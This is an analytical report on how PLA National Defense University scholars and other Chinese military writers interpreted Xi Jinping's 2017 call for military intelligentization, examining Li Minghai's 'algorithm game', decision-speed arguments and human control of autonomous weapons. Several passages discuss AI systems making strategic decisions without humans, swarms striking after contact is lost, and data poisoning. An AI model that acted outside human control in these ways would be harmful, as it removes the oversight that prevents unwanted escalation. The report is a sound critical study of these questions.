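# How China's National Defense University interpreted Xi Jinping's 2017 call to accelerate military intelligentization

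## The 2017 phrase and the university that explained it

Military intelligentization (军事智能化) is the Chinese military's name for applying artificial intelligence and autonomous systems to all military work, from weapons and command to training and supply. The term entered the Chinese Communist Party's highest policy document in October 2017, when Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the armed forces, told the Party's 19th Congress that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) should speed it up. Xi did not define the term, and over the following years officers and military academics worked out what it meant, mostly in newspaper essays. Some of them taught at the PLA National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing, which trains the military's senior commanders. In this report, NDU always means the Chinese university, not the American one of the same name, whose staff also write about intelligentization.

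### The official wording

The military chapter, the tenth of thirteen in Xi's congress report, has nine characters on the subject: 加快军事智能化发展, "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The phrase is in the middle of a long sentence about readiness for war, right after Xi asks for realistic training and better use of military force. He then calls on the PLA to improve two capabilities: 基于网络信息体系的联合作战能力, the ability of several services to fight jointly over a shared information network, and 全域作战能力, the ability to fight in all domains. The sentence ends with the purposes of these measures, which are to shape the strategic situation, manage crises, deter war and win it.

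The same chapter sets a timetable for the PLA. By 2020 it was to basically achieve mechanization, make major progress in informationization (the spread of networks, sensors and precision weapons) and greatly improve its strategic capabilities. It is to basically complete its modernization by 2035 and become a world-class force by the middle of the century. The timetable gives no date for intelligentization. Xi also didn't name a technology, explain whether intelligentization comes after informationization or runs alongside it, or indicate what machines might be allowed to decide. The word 智能化 appears once more in the report, in a passage on social governance, where it evidently means something like "smart" administration, but Xi didn't explain it there either.

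The official English translation of the speech, in Xi's collected works, differs slightly from the Chinese. Xi (2021), *Secure a Decisive Victory in Building a Moderately Prosperous Society*, renders the nine characters as an instruction to "speed up development of intelligent military". It drops the suffix 化, which marks a process like the English "-ization", and translates the phrase for "all domains" as "multidimensional conditions".

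Translation matters more in the next official text, the State Council Information Office's July 2019 defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, which applies the word to warfare itself.

| Document | Chinese | Closer translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress report, 2017 | 加快军事智能化发展 | accelerate the development of military intelligentization | speed up development of intelligent military |
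| Congress report, 2017 | 全域作战能力 | all-domain combat capability | the ability to fight under multidimensional conditions |
| White paper, 2019 | 战争形态加速向信息化战争演变 | the form of war is evolving faster toward informationized war | War is evolving in form towards informationized warfare |
| White paper, 2019 | 智能化战争初现端倪 | intelligentized war is showing its first signs | intelligent warfare is on the horizon |

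The official English text of *China's National Defense in the New Era* puts intelligentized war "on the horizon", which sounds more distant than the Chinese, where its first signs (端倪) have already appeared. The official English also omits 加速, "accelerating". The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) restored that word but kept "on the horizon". Neither the Chinese nor the English suggests that China thought such a war had arrived. A few lines later, *China's National Defense in the New Era* acknowledges that the PLA has not finished mechanizing, urgently needs more informationization, and risks falling a technological generation behind.

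Masaaki Yatsuzuka of NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, compared the 2019 sentence with its counterpart in the 2015 white paper. The earlier text mentioned only a shift in the form of war toward informationization; the clause about intelligentized war was new in 2019. Yatsuzuka took this to mean that the PLA had reached a certain consensus about preparing for such a war. He found it much less clear how far PLA writers had worked out how the new kind of war differed from the old.

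In October 2020 a plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for faster integrated development of mechanization, informationization and intelligentization, and Xi's report to the 20th Congress in 2022 kept the formula. It answered one question from 2017 by calling for the three to be developed together. Xi called in July 2026 for wider military use of autonomous technologies and AI, and raised the matter at a Politburo study session, according to Syzov (Сизов, 2026) in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian news article that links to Bloomberg's coverage.

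### Three stages of warfare

The order of the three words in that formula comes from a theory of history in which PLA writers divide the past into forms of war (战争形态). An essay in PLA Daily (2019), the army's newspaper, distinguishes these forms mainly by the technology of the principal weapons. It also considers how an army organizes its forces and how it uses them in operations, both of which follow from weapons technology. A new form of war has appeared only when all three have changed in turn. By this standard, humanity has been through wars of cold weapons (blades and bows), wars of firearms, mechanized war and informationized war.

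Iida (飯田, 2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of PLA thinking on AI, uses a 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's highest research institute, to explain the step from mechanized to informationized war. The textbook describes war as made of matter, energy and information. A mechanized army wins with matter and energy, by killing people and destroying things. Once information technology has spread through the forces, an army can also target the enemy's chain of command, for instance with cyberattacks, and paralyze an opponent without physically destroying it. Intelligentized war would be the next step, with AI and autonomous systems as the main means of fighting.

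By PLA Daily's own test, that step still lay ahead. Its essay of June 20, 2019, described war as moving into the higher stage of informationized war, with "intelligentized" features increasingly visible. One month later, the white paper used "intelligentized war" as a separate term. Official and semi-official texts thus disagreed, or at least had not settled, on whether this was a new form of war or the late phase of the existing one. The stages also overlapped in practice, because the army was under orders to accelerate the third before it had completed the first.

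### Why the phrase needed interpreters

The PLA is the Party's army before it is the state's, so a Party congress report binds it. Yamaguchi (山口, 2017), in *中国共産党第 19 回全国代表大会の基礎的分析*, written within weeks of the congress, highlights the demand that the Party's "thinking on strengthening the military" guide all defense work, and notes the weight that the word "thinking" (思想) carries in Party language. Units were already studying the text, but such documents are terse. The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022) notes that the key words in the 2022 congress report are highly official but still need interpretation.

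Officers could not ignore Xi's call, but they could not carry it out until someone had worked out what it required. In principle, the detail belongs in the military strategic guidelines (军事战略方针), the top-level strategy that the Party's Central Military Commission sets, but the PLA does not publish them. NIDS thought the commission might have adopted a new version around January 2019, because a phrase used in the newspapers had changed. The public record consists of work by scholars, who routinely explain the leadership's wording. Yatsuzuka observed that Chinese debate about an intelligentized army became active quite suddenly after Xi's speech.

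### NDU and its neighbors

Three PLA institutions with similar names contributed to that debate, and foreign accounts often confuse them. NDU teaches strategy and joint operations to officers on their way to senior command. AMS is a research institute that mainly studies military theory and, since the reforms of the late 2010s, military science more broadly. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's university of science and engineering.

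The reform chapter of the 2019 white paper *新时代的中国国防*, in Xinhua's bilingual text, says that the PLA and the armed police cut their universities and colleges from 77 to 44 and reorganized both NDU and the National University of Defense Technology. In research, the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) leads, the institutes of the individual services do most of the research, and the schools supplement it. Official responsibility for military theory therefore belongs to AMS, not to the NDU professors who write about future war. Their writing matters because they teach the people who may one day have to command in such a war.

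Both NDU and AMS publish a strategy textbook called *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), which has caused much misattribution. Iida used the AMS book, while the 2020 edition that foreign analysts quote on intelligentized war is from NDU.

### What counts as whose view

The texts also differ in authority. Official documents such as the congress report and the white paper have the most, since they commit the Party and the state, but they give the least detail. A textbook comes next because a university puts its name on it and teaches from it. A signed essay in PLA Daily ranks lower. The editors' approval gives it some authority, since the press is controlled, but the argument is the author's.

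An article written for *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, would carry real authority, but the journal's website also appears to have reposted articles from other publications. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey by the American defense research organization CNA, links in its notes to the Qiushi site for pieces from PLA Daily and from Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, yet its table of sources has no entry for Qiushi. A repost adds no authority, so a piece with a Qiushi address is best ranked by where it first appeared, which will often be a newspaper.

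CNA's survey is the fullest English account of what PLA writers made of the term, and much of the foreign discussion relies on such surveys. Its analysts collected 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020. About 36 of them (69 percent) came from PLA Daily, and AMS authors wrote more than a quarter of the total. CNA warns that the articles may not represent official policy. Because the collection starts in the month of the congress, it cannot show what PLA writers thought before Xi used the phrase. CNA's usual term for the people whose articles it surveyed, "PRC writers", covers a mixed group in which AMS has a large part.

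PLA writing on intelligentization comes from many institutions besides NDU. NIDS quotes, among others, a deputy chief of staff of the Eastern Theater Command, who wants the PLA to seize "control of intelligence" (制智权) as earlier armies sought control of the sea and air, and staff of an academy for border and coastal defense, who hope AI will help manage disputed waters. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* relays the views of Shi Haiming, an associate professor at NUDT, who expects AI to upgrade the whole military chain. The recent articles Syzov describes, on algorithms that draw up plans for commanders, come from the Army Engineering University and NUDT. None of these people speaks for NDU. An unsigned summary of "PLA thinking", or a PLA Daily essay that gives no affiliation, is therefore weak evidence of the university's views, even where NDU authors agree with it.

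### Before and during the congress

The idea of military intelligentization predates Xi's 2017 call. In January 2016, 21 months before the congress, the army's own newspaper, PLA Daily, published an essay on the subject by Pang Hongliang, who is usually counted among the NDU writers. Whatever his affiliation, the essay appeared somewhat earlier than the date NIDS gives for the phrase "intelligent warfare", which it says began appearing in Chinese papers and journals around 2017.

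Other evidence also suggests that this work began before Xi's call. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("digitization"), an English-language article from June 2017, already described PLA leaders' hopes of benefiting from a shift toward "intelligentized" warfare. It also mentions a research institute for intelligent equipment, founded in late 2016 with PLA support to work on robotics, unmanned systems and military brain science. Xi's verb, 加快 ("accelerate"), fits this history because it implies that the effort was already under way.

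At the congress itself, however, NDU's leadership seems to have taken little notice of the phrase. On October 20, 2017, two days after the speech, a newspaper printed Xinhua's *阔步迈向世界一流军队* (2017) ("Striding toward a world-class military"), a collection of reactions from PLA delegates. One of them was Wu Jieming, NDU's political commissar, the officer responsible for Party work at the university. Wu praised the report's strategic layout and listed its elements: political loyalty, reform, science and technology, the rule of law, then newer emphases that included realistic combat, innovation and civil-military integration, and finally the new development strategy. Intelligentization does not appear in his remarks or anywhere else in the printed article, although the article quotes the targets for 2020, 2035 and mid-century in full.

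This is a press digest of Wu's views, and he may have said more in the delegation's meetings. Its omission of the nine characters is notable because later accounts make them look like the obvious military headline of the congress. Wu, the head of Party work at NDU, or at least the reporters who condensed his remarks, gave the timetable more prominence. Just over a year later, in November 2018, Li Minghai, an associate professor at the same university, defined intelligentized war for PLA Daily's readers.

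## What intelligentized war is and how it would be won

Li's definition appeared in PLA Daily on November 6, 2018, in an essay on what was pushing war toward intelligentization. On January 15, 2019, the paper printed Li's 智能化战争的制胜机理变在哪里 ("Where the winning mechanism of intelligentized war has changed"), and the magazine *Qianxian* (前线) carried another essay on the theme that February. In PLA usage, a winning mechanism (制胜机理) is a causal account of why one side wins in a given form of war. Li gives the fullest such account by a writer whose NDU post is reasonably certain.

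Foreign accounts disagree about that post. Brent Eastwood, in China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield* (2019), called Li an analyst from PLA Daily, probably mistaking the newspaper for Li's employer. Yatsuzuka at NIDS and Bill Gertz in The Washington Times (2019) both place Li at NDU. Howard Wang and John Dotson give the most detail in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (2019), describing Li as a senior colonel and deputy director of the War and Crisis Response Center in NDU's National Security College. They also make Li deputy secretary of the university's Party committee, which would be an odd job for the deputy director of a single center to hold as well. One of the two pages they cite for the biography is about a university opening a school of cyberspace security, so they may have confused Li with someone of the same name, but Li's NDU affiliation doesn't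 depend on the Party post.

### The definition and the line it draws

In Yatsuzuka's translation, Li defines intelligentized war as an integrated war based on Internet of Things systems, in which weapons, sensors and vehicles are all connected and produce data. In such a war, forces use intelligent weapons with methods designed for those weapons. They fight on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "intellectual" domains.

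The third component means that an army that buys the machines but keeps its old tactics is not yet fighting this kind of war. A PLA Daily commentary from October 2026 similarly argues that the technology of muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons never changed war on its own, and that a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting power.

"Intellectual" most likely translates 认知, usually rendered "cognitive", which refers to what people on the other side perceive and believe. Iida found PLA writers extending the battlefield into a virtual space that includes the minds of national leaders and commanders. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, goes further in *New Tech, New Concepts*. He thinks human cognition is the focus of the whole concept and that Beijing means to use it to gain control of Taiwan without a conventional war. Li's definition only partly supports this reading, since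 the cognitive domain is one of seven and the definition also requires weapons.

Much of the definition would also fit an informationized war fought with better equipment. Li distinguishes intelligentized war from informationized war more sharply in the two 2019 essays, and Wang and Dotson quote three contrasts from them.

| | Informationized war | Intelligentized war |
|---|---|---|
| Main element of operations | information leads (信息主导) | machines do the main fighting (机器主战) |
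| Form of the contest | system against system (体系对抗) | algorithm game (算法博弈) |
| Way of deciding | the human brain (人脑决策) | intelligent decision-making (智能决策) |

Other Chinese authors doubt that intelligentized war differs so sharply from informationized war. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, civilian scholars at China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, argued in 2020 that AI makes individual units more capable, makes unmanned ones cheaper, and lets forces fight in decentralized networks. They concluded that this is still informationized war, now built on intelligent units. In November 2026 Yuan Yi and two co-authors wrote in PLA Daily that future war remains a confrontation of system against system, which Li had said algorithms would displace. The PLA is also cautious in its official vocabulary. It has just issued a new dictionary of military terms, with more than 80 percent of the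 content changed since 2011 and new entries such as saturation attack by unmanned swarms. Yet an AMS expert who worked on the dictionary told PLA Daily that it met the needs of joint operations under "informationized" conditions.

The claim that the algorithm game would decide a clash between two systems is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it would replace such clashes.

### From algorithms to victory

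In a passage translated by The Washington Times, Li argues that the side with better algorithms can forecast the battlefield quickly and accurately and so find the best way to fight. Those algorithms depend on data, and Li blames the "fog" of battle on data that nobody can process in time, so a force that processes data faster would see more of the battlefield. For computing power, Li relies on quantum computers, which he expects to speed up the work exponentially and keep producing new plans as the enemy moves. A "cloud brain" would link combat units to this shared intelligence, though Eastwood notes that Li offers no concrete steps toward building one.

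Better prediction then gives a force the initiative. With earlier warning and faster decisions, it can deploy and strike before the enemy is ready, and achieve greater surprise. The last step is 未战而先胜, which the two English accounts translate as prevailing before the battle, or winning before the war.

That phrase could mean that the enemy gives in without a fight, or that the two sides still fight but the outcome is settled before the first shot. Li's talk of pre-emptive attacks fits the second meaning better. Under the first, the enemy would have to know it was going to lose. A secret lead in algorithms cannot persuade it of that, and revealing the lead gives it a reason to look for countermeasures.

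The essay is a professor's argument, though Gertz presented it as an outline of how the PLA "plans" to use AI. Parts of it lack rigor. Li claims, for example, that massed robots may produce more power than a nuclear explosion. The essay's combat example is a Russian assault in Syria in late 2015 with ten unmanned ground vehicles and one drone, which reportedly killed 70 Islamic State fighters. Even if the report is accurate, the militants had no robots, so the example can't show what happens when both sides have good algorithms.

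### False data and an enemy that adapts

Li's explanation of the fog of war covers only part of the problem. Faster processing should reduce the uncertainty that comes from a backlog of unread data, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that an enemy creates by hiding and lying. A force that can find and hit a target in ten minutes will still waste its strikes if it mistakes decoys for real targets.

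In February 2020, a PLA Daily contributor described informationized operations as war with "people in the loop" and intelligentized operations as war with "data in the loop", and concluded that control of data is the first thing to fight over. If so, data are also the first thing to attack. Another contributor warned in May 2020 that algorithms built on big data are still vulnerable to data poisoning, and that breaking into a likely enemy's systems is normal in war. In November 2026, Sheng Fei and two co-authors added that when connected systems act on one another's outputs without waiting for people, the failure of a single node can spread until the whole network collapses.

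The PLA's likely opponents have drawn the same conclusion. Zhang Zhiwei, writing in a journal of Taiwan's navy about PLA wargames built around the algorithm game, recommends contaminating the PLA's data and deceiving its systems in the field.

Another difficulty, implied by Li's own term, is that the enemy adapts. Wang and Dotson point out that "algorithm game" comes from algorithmic game theory, a field that draws on computer science, game theory and behavioral economics to study contests among parties with competing interests. In such a contest each side is trying to predict the other, and an enemy may change its plans because it expects them to be forecast. The best strategy can even be random. If a guard picks each night's route by rolling dice, no amount of computing will let an intruder predict the next one. A better algorithm can still find the odds and the best response to them, which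 is useful but falls short of the accurate forecast Li promises.

Later PLA writing has moved some way in this direction. In PLA Daily in November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng argue that a commander should stop looking for the best plan because it keeps changing as the two sides interact. They recommend estimating the odds and costs of several plans and settling for a satisfactory one, whereas Li had expected algorithms to find the optimal method.

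### Whether a lead lasts

The argument also holds only if the lead in algorithms lasts until the war and through it. Yuan and co-authors give the most direct reason to doubt this. They write that an army can rarely collect much real and detailed data about its opponent in peacetime. Once fighting starts, the opponent exposes its equipment and the tactics it held in reserve, and the data multiply. The most useful learning thus happens after the war has begun, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which one side wins beforehand.

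They consider a force's ability to adapt during the war as important as its initial capability. A fighter that meets a new jamming technique could pass the lesson to other aircraft within minutes, and a secret weapon would lose its surprise after a few uses. They think a quick victory would be very difficult for either of two nearly equal sides. But the losing side may not catch up, because if one side learns faster throughout, the gap grows as the war goes on. Sheng and co-authors share this view. It is a weaker version of Li's claim, limited to the rate of learning in a long war.

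None of these later PLA Daily essays identifies its authors as NDU faculty, so the essays can't be counted as the university's revision of Li's argument.

### Three days to ten minutes

Writers often illustrate the link between speed and victory with the American officer John Boyd's OODA decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act). Li Minghai expects unmanned systems to shorten it greatly. The best-known PLA figures come from a different essay, 警惕智能化作战新挑战 ("Be alert to the new challenges of intelligentized operations"), by Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu, published in PLA Daily on May 18, 2021. Li Shihua and Li Minghai are different people, and nothing printed with the essay connects any of its three authors to NDU.

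| War | Cycle time given | Shortening from the previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24 times |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | about 9 times |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | about 2 times |

For the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, they describe drones that found and struck targets almost simultaneously.

The trend is plausible, at least for the time between spotting a target and hitting it. But the authors don't explain what they measured or where the numbers come from, and a three-day planning cycle may not be comparable to a ten-minute strike. The gains also shrink, from 69 hours at the first step to nine minutes at the last, which fits the remark by Yuan and co-authors that strike speed is close to its physical limits and brings diminishing returns.

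The figures have a larger gap as evidence about who wins, because they give one time per war and none for the losing side. Boyd's idea is about relative speed. A force with a ten-minute cycle can act twice in the time an enemy with a twenty-minute cycle takes to act once, but if both need ten minutes, neither has an advantage. The American-led side in all four wars was also far stronger in aircraft, precision weapons and money, so the figures can't separate the effect of speed from the effects of its other advantages.

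The outcomes don't follow the cycle times either. The Gulf War had the slowest cycle in the table, yet it was over in about six weeks. In Afghanistan the cycle was down to 19 minutes, but the Taliban were back in power twenty years later. In Iraq the invasion took Baghdad in three weeks, but an insurgency of many years followed. In an essay on protection on the same page of PLA Daily, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao write that during the Kosovo war Yugoslav forces hid in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 percent of their fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. NATO still got its way, through pressure that left most of that army intact.

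Fast cycles clearly help a force kill targets that show themselves, but whether that decides a war depends on what the war is about and what the loser can do afterward. The three authors never claim that speed alone is decisive. They list the shrinking cycle among the dangers of intelligentized war because a commander's window of advantage closes almost as soon as it opens. In the same essay, they warn that the course of operations is becoming harder to predict.

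### The algorithm game and control of a war

Wang and Dotson saw a further use for Li's idea in war control, which they define, following the 2013 AMS strategy textbook, as the ability to regulate the intensity and scope of fighting so that it serves national policy. Under the textbook's limits, a conflict must not threaten the state's survival, set off simultaneous crises at home and abroad, fundamentally harm the economy, or derail the country's development goals. Wang and Dotson write that within those limits, PLA theory treats escalation as a usable tool if commanders can adjust it precisely. One reason for the interest in keeping wars small, according to Yatsuzuka, is that the Party's legitimacy depends on economic growth.

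To achieve such precision, a commander has to steer the PLA's own forces and limit how the enemy can respond by striking its weapons and information systems. Above all, the commander has to know how the enemy will react. Wang and Dotson think this has so far been beyond human ability, but that Li's algorithms might make it possible. The link between Li's algorithms and war control is their inference, since the sentences they quote from Li are about prediction and methods of fighting, and none mentions war control. They add that, as far as they knew, Li's ideas had not entered formal PLA doctrine, and that commanders might refuse to let computers make such decisions.

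The opposite worry is that machine speed makes escalation harder to control. The contributor to PLA Daily argued in May 2020 that when AI speeds up one side's decisions, the other side has less time to respond. Fearing it will lose the initiative, it becomes much more inclined to strike first. The contributor also warned that a misjudgment by a system with authority over strategy could be catastrophic, but that the great powers are in a prisoner's dilemma because none dares to hold back alone. Jia and Wang are less worried and expect AI to strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers without upsetting nuclear stability.

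Controlling a war also requires an opponent that can notice a signal, think it over and call off its forces. Faster attacks leave less time for this, and attacks on the enemy's information systems may cut the links its leaders would use to order a halt.

Li doesn't answer this worry in any of the passages that Wang and Dotson, Eastwood and Gertz quote. Li recommends earlier warning, shorter decisions, pre-emptive attack and more surprise, which are close to the conditions the 2020 contributor fears. The only defense available in the argument is accurate prediction, since a side that could foresee every reaction would know how far it could safely go. But prediction is least reliable against an enemy that deceives and adapts, as armed powers do in a crisis. Sheng and co-authors propose checkpoints at which a decision passes to people whenever the system's confidence is low, but each checkpoint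 would use some of the time that Li's mechanism is meant to save.

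## Whether people remain decisive

Sheng and co-authors' proposal to hand uncertain decisions back to people fits an old PLA teaching. In 1938, while China was fighting a better-armed Japan, Mao Zedong wrote that weapons are important in war but that people decide it. A contributor to PLA Daily repeated this almost word for word in March 2023, writing that the main factor in victory is people, not things (人而不是物). The essay was about "people's war", Mao's strategy of mobilizing the population behind the army. The contributor noted that the 2022 congress report included a call to develop the strategy and tactics of people's war further.

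The same congress report kept the call for intelligentization, which moves work from people to machines. Li Minghai's formulas about machines fighting and making decisions are hard to reconcile with Mao's emphasis on people. PLA writers can't openly drop either demand, so they usually try to show that the two are compatible. Some simply assert it, as Li Jiyong did in a May 2020 PLA Daily essay on the future of infantry, which said that people's leading role undoubtedly grows as technology advances.

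Jia Yushu (2020), of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, scorns this habit in *现代化战争中的人和装备* ("People and equipment in modern war"). Jia allows that the slogan may be sound as abstract philosophy but finds it laughable in concrete cases, because there are many kinds of people and many kinds of equipment. Jia thinks anyone who uses the slogan should first settle which people it refers to.

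Mao meant soldiers and civilians whose willingness to fight could make up for poor weapons. Writers on intelligentized war mostly mean commanders, and the people who build and supervise the machines. The subject has shifted from where an army gets its strength to who is in control, and the essays run together three claims about control:

- People decide the aims of a war: whether to fight, what for, and when to stop.
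- People command operations: they choose a plan, assign forces to it and change it as events unfold.
- People approve each strike: someone considers the target and agrees before the weapon hits it.

An army could satisfy the first claim and neither of the others.

### Three arguments for human primacy

CNA found three arguments for human primacy in the articles it surveyed. One is that machines need people to design and manage them. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's updated English version of the Japanese study, quotes a typical statement of this argument by Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces. Wang argues that deep learning and smart chips are products of human wisdom, and that people remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare".

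But designing a weapon is different from controlling it in use. The engineer who designs a naval mine does not choose which ship sets it off. If people matter chiefly as designers, the decisive ones may be programmers who finished their work years before the war, and an army would not call that work command. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei wrote in PLA Daily in May 2020 that several AI systems operating on one battlefield may come into conflict and cause accidents. The designer of any one system can hardly test for that in advance.

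CNA also found the argument that war aims at the will of a human opponent. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm 2020) describes a similar argument in a January 2020 PLA Daily essay, which held that AI may change the character of war, but war is still violence for a political end, with people at its center. That is true of the people under attack, but it doesn't follow that people must direct the attack, since a government can surrender to autonomous missiles.

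The argument better supports keeping people in charge of political decisions, because someone has to judge whether the enemy is ready to give in and on what terms to stop. Machines may still do part of that work. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, in their November 2026 essay in PLA Daily, expect algorithms to identify an enemy command's distinctive habits from masses of communications data.

The remaining argument is that machines lack creativity, which could stop being true as the technology changes. Zhang and Meng already expect a system to contradict a commander's intuition at times, or to suggest a plan the commander has never considered.

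CNA found a minority of writers who expect the speed and complexity of war eventually to push people out of the decision loop. Others don't go that far but give reasons that support this view. In PLA Daily in 2021, Li Shihua and co-authors called decisions based only on commanders' experience "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). Dong Jianmin, whom Iida cites, argues that the human brain and senses cannot absorb so much fast-changing information, and that a commander working alone will decide too late. Dong proposes a system that prompts the commander, which keeps a person in the loop but lets the machine determine how fast decisions are made.

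The minority's argument is strong for shooting down an incoming missile, because even a brilliant idea is useless if it comes a minute late. It is much weaker for the decision to start a war, which leaders may consider for months.

### NDU's place in the debate

Li Minghai is the only writer in this debate with both a well-documented NDU post and a recorded view on whether people remain decisive, and that view is mixed. CNA cites Li on the value of human creativity and also on the prospect that machines will displace people.

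The 2019 essay on the winning mechanism contains both ideas because, as Iida explains, it describes three kinds of "intelligentized decision". In the first, people make the high-level decisions that require a degree of art, because they are better at creativity, flexibility and initiative. Machines process the data, because they are fast and precise and do not tire. In the second, the "cloud brain" becomes central to command, and can reconfigure its network quickly after a cyberattack. The third depends on further progress in neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI. Li expects that such systems could deepen their self-awareness and make strategic decisions with no human involvement.

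That last forecast is more radical than the usual warning about speed. Most writers who would let machines decide start with fast, narrow tasks and keep strategy for people. In Li's third stage, machines take over strategy too, and the claim that people decide the aims of war no longer holds. Li presents this as a forecast that depends on the technology, not as advice to the PLA. But it means the division of labor Li describes when praising human ingenuity may be temporary.

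Other evidence from the university is thin. In a July 2018 PLA Daily essay, Li Shijiang, whom Iida places at NDU's Joint Operations College, and two co-authors argued that intelligent technology would greatly alter human thinking and ways of fighting. Iida reports nothing from them on who should make decisions.

Ma Rongsheng's essay 智能化战争研究离不开辩证思维 ("Research on intelligentized war cannot do without dialectical thinking") appeared on Qiushi's website in July 2019. CNA cites it three times in discussing the role of people but gives no institution for Ma. In Marxist usage, dialectical thinking means studying opposed things through their effects on each other, and Jia Yushu calls the relation between people and equipment the core of military dialectics. Ma's title therefore reads as a caution against treating either people or equipment as all that matters. Because Ma's post is unconfirmed, Ma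 counts as part of the wider Chinese debate, as do the other authors in this section except Li Minghai and Li Shijiang's group.

### Control at different levels

In that wider debate, the usual answer is cooperation between people and machines. CNA found that 34 of 52 articles discuss human-machine teaming. Teaming covers very different relationships, so the count doesn't measure support for human command. According to Iida, for example, Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao expect people and machines to stop being master and servant and become partners. Iida found no consensus on how to divide decisions between people and machines, and no fixed Chinese term for joint decision-making.

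CNA found that writers want the firmest human control at the strategic level and accept looser control at the tactical level. Iida summarizes an April 2019 essay by Yuan Yun and two co-authors from AMS that shows how this might work.

| Level | Role of AI | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Auxiliary | Command over personnel, when to start and end combat, weapons that can cause mass casualties |
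| Campaign | Partial authority over planning, assigning tasks, choosing targets and allocating resources | The rest of the command |
| Tactical | Command authority in air, missile and network defense | Direct command in politically sensitive, special or complex cases |

Yuan and co-authors would keep final strategic authority with people no matter how fast AI improves. This position directly conflicts with Li Minghai's third kind of decision.

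The tactical exceptions are hard to apply. Suppose an air-defense system is authorized to fire, and an unidentified aircraft approaches during a crisis. If the aircraft belongs to a neutral country, the case is politically sensitive and a person should take over. But the system has to identify the case as sensitive before it can alert anyone, and it may have only seconds. Human control would then depend on the machine correctly detecting when a human is needed. People could instead define the sensitive cases beforehand, by place or type of target, but this would cover only the cases they anticipate.

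### Weaknesses that PLA writers admit

One reason to keep people involved is that the machines are not yet very good. CNA found that PLA writers acknowledge weaknesses in AI. In April 2023 a contributor to PLA Daily wrote that unmanned platforms had low intelligence and little autonomy, and still performed too poorly for a fast, hard-fought battlefield. The contributor nevertheless considered it limiting for crews in nearby manned vehicles to control them entirely, and wanted machines that could hold formation, avoid threats and carry out a crew's orders with some independence.

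In PLA Daily in May 2020, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang complained of a similar weakness in wargames run by computers, which are too rigid because someone must define every dimension of a problem in advance. They would let computers handle movement and energy use, and have people make command decisions and judge damage. They also claimed that wargaming had become less effective as computers took it over, and that its most famous successes, including the games before Pearl Harbor and Midway, came earlier. Midway is an awkward example because, by the usual account, the Japanese game showed aircraft carriers sinking and the officer in charge overruled the result, so human intervention removed the most useful finding.

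People share some of the weaknesses of machines. In April 2021 a contributor to PLA Daily warned that deception will extend from people to machines that learn from data and choose and attack targets on their own. The contributor cited the Normandy landing in 1944, before which the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to Calais as to Normandy, bombed twice as many targets there and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs. The pattern misled even the celebrated German commander Erwin Rommel. The risk of false data is a good reason to check a machine's conclusions against other sources, but a person who relies on the same data may be no harder to fool.

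Xu and Yang feared that human supervision might greatly weaken or disappear as AI spreads from tactics to strategic decisions. That can happen without anyone deciding to remove people, because an officer who has to approve a hundred recommendations an hour will soon approve them without reading them.

### A swarm that loses contact

A drone swarm shows how much the three claims about control can differ. Suppose a commander sends a hundred drones to destroy mobile missile launchers in a defined area, and jamming then cuts the link. The drones' next action depends on the rule that the commander or the designers chose beforehand.

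| Rule after losing contact | People decide the aim | People command the operation | People approve each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break off and return | Yes | Yes, by a rule set in advance | Yes, because the drones make no unapproved strikes |
| Attack only targets approved before launch | Yes, as it stood at launch | In advance only | Yes, but on old information |
| Find and attack launchers independently | Yes, as it stood at launch | Only through the design and the plan | No |

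The first claim holds under every rule, at least at launch, so even a swarm that nobody can see or stop is compatible with the doctrine that people decide wars. The claim can fail later if the two governments agree to a ceasefire while the drones are out of contact, because the third rule would have the drones go on attacking for an aim their leaders have given up. Yuan and co-authors reserve the ending of combat for people, but here people would have ended it without being able to make their own weapons comply. Requiring the drones to land after a set time would shorten the danger but not remove it.

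Whether people still command the swarm depends on what counts as command. Dahm writes that the PLA believes command can be "built-in" to the design of a system and to its plans, so that forces cut off from headquarters can still act sensibly. On that view, the commander who chose the area, the type of target and the time limit still commands the drones when they are out of contact. This is reasonable for events the planners foresaw. But if refugees unexpectedly fill the road where the launchers are hiding, nobody can change the plan.

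The third claim holds only if the PLA accepts a military disadvantage. If drones return home when they lose contact, an enemy can defeat a swarm with a jammer. Approving targets before the drones take off is little use against mobile launchers. The third rule avoids both problems, and PLA writing on swarms tends to favor it. Iida quotes a 2019 PLA Daily definition in which the platforms organize themselves and adapt under the control of "swarm operational algorithms". That definition describes an ambition, and the 2023 complaint about low autonomy suggests that the PLA's machines were still some way from achieving it.

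Zhang and Meng, whose institution PLA Daily does not give, make a similar case in their essay on how intelligentized war changes the way commanders understand a battle. They sum up the division of work as 人脑定性、机器定量 (the human brain judges the nature of a situation and the machine handles quantities). Algorithms sort and connect data within seconds or milliseconds, which frees people to make strategic judgments, weigh values and think creatively.

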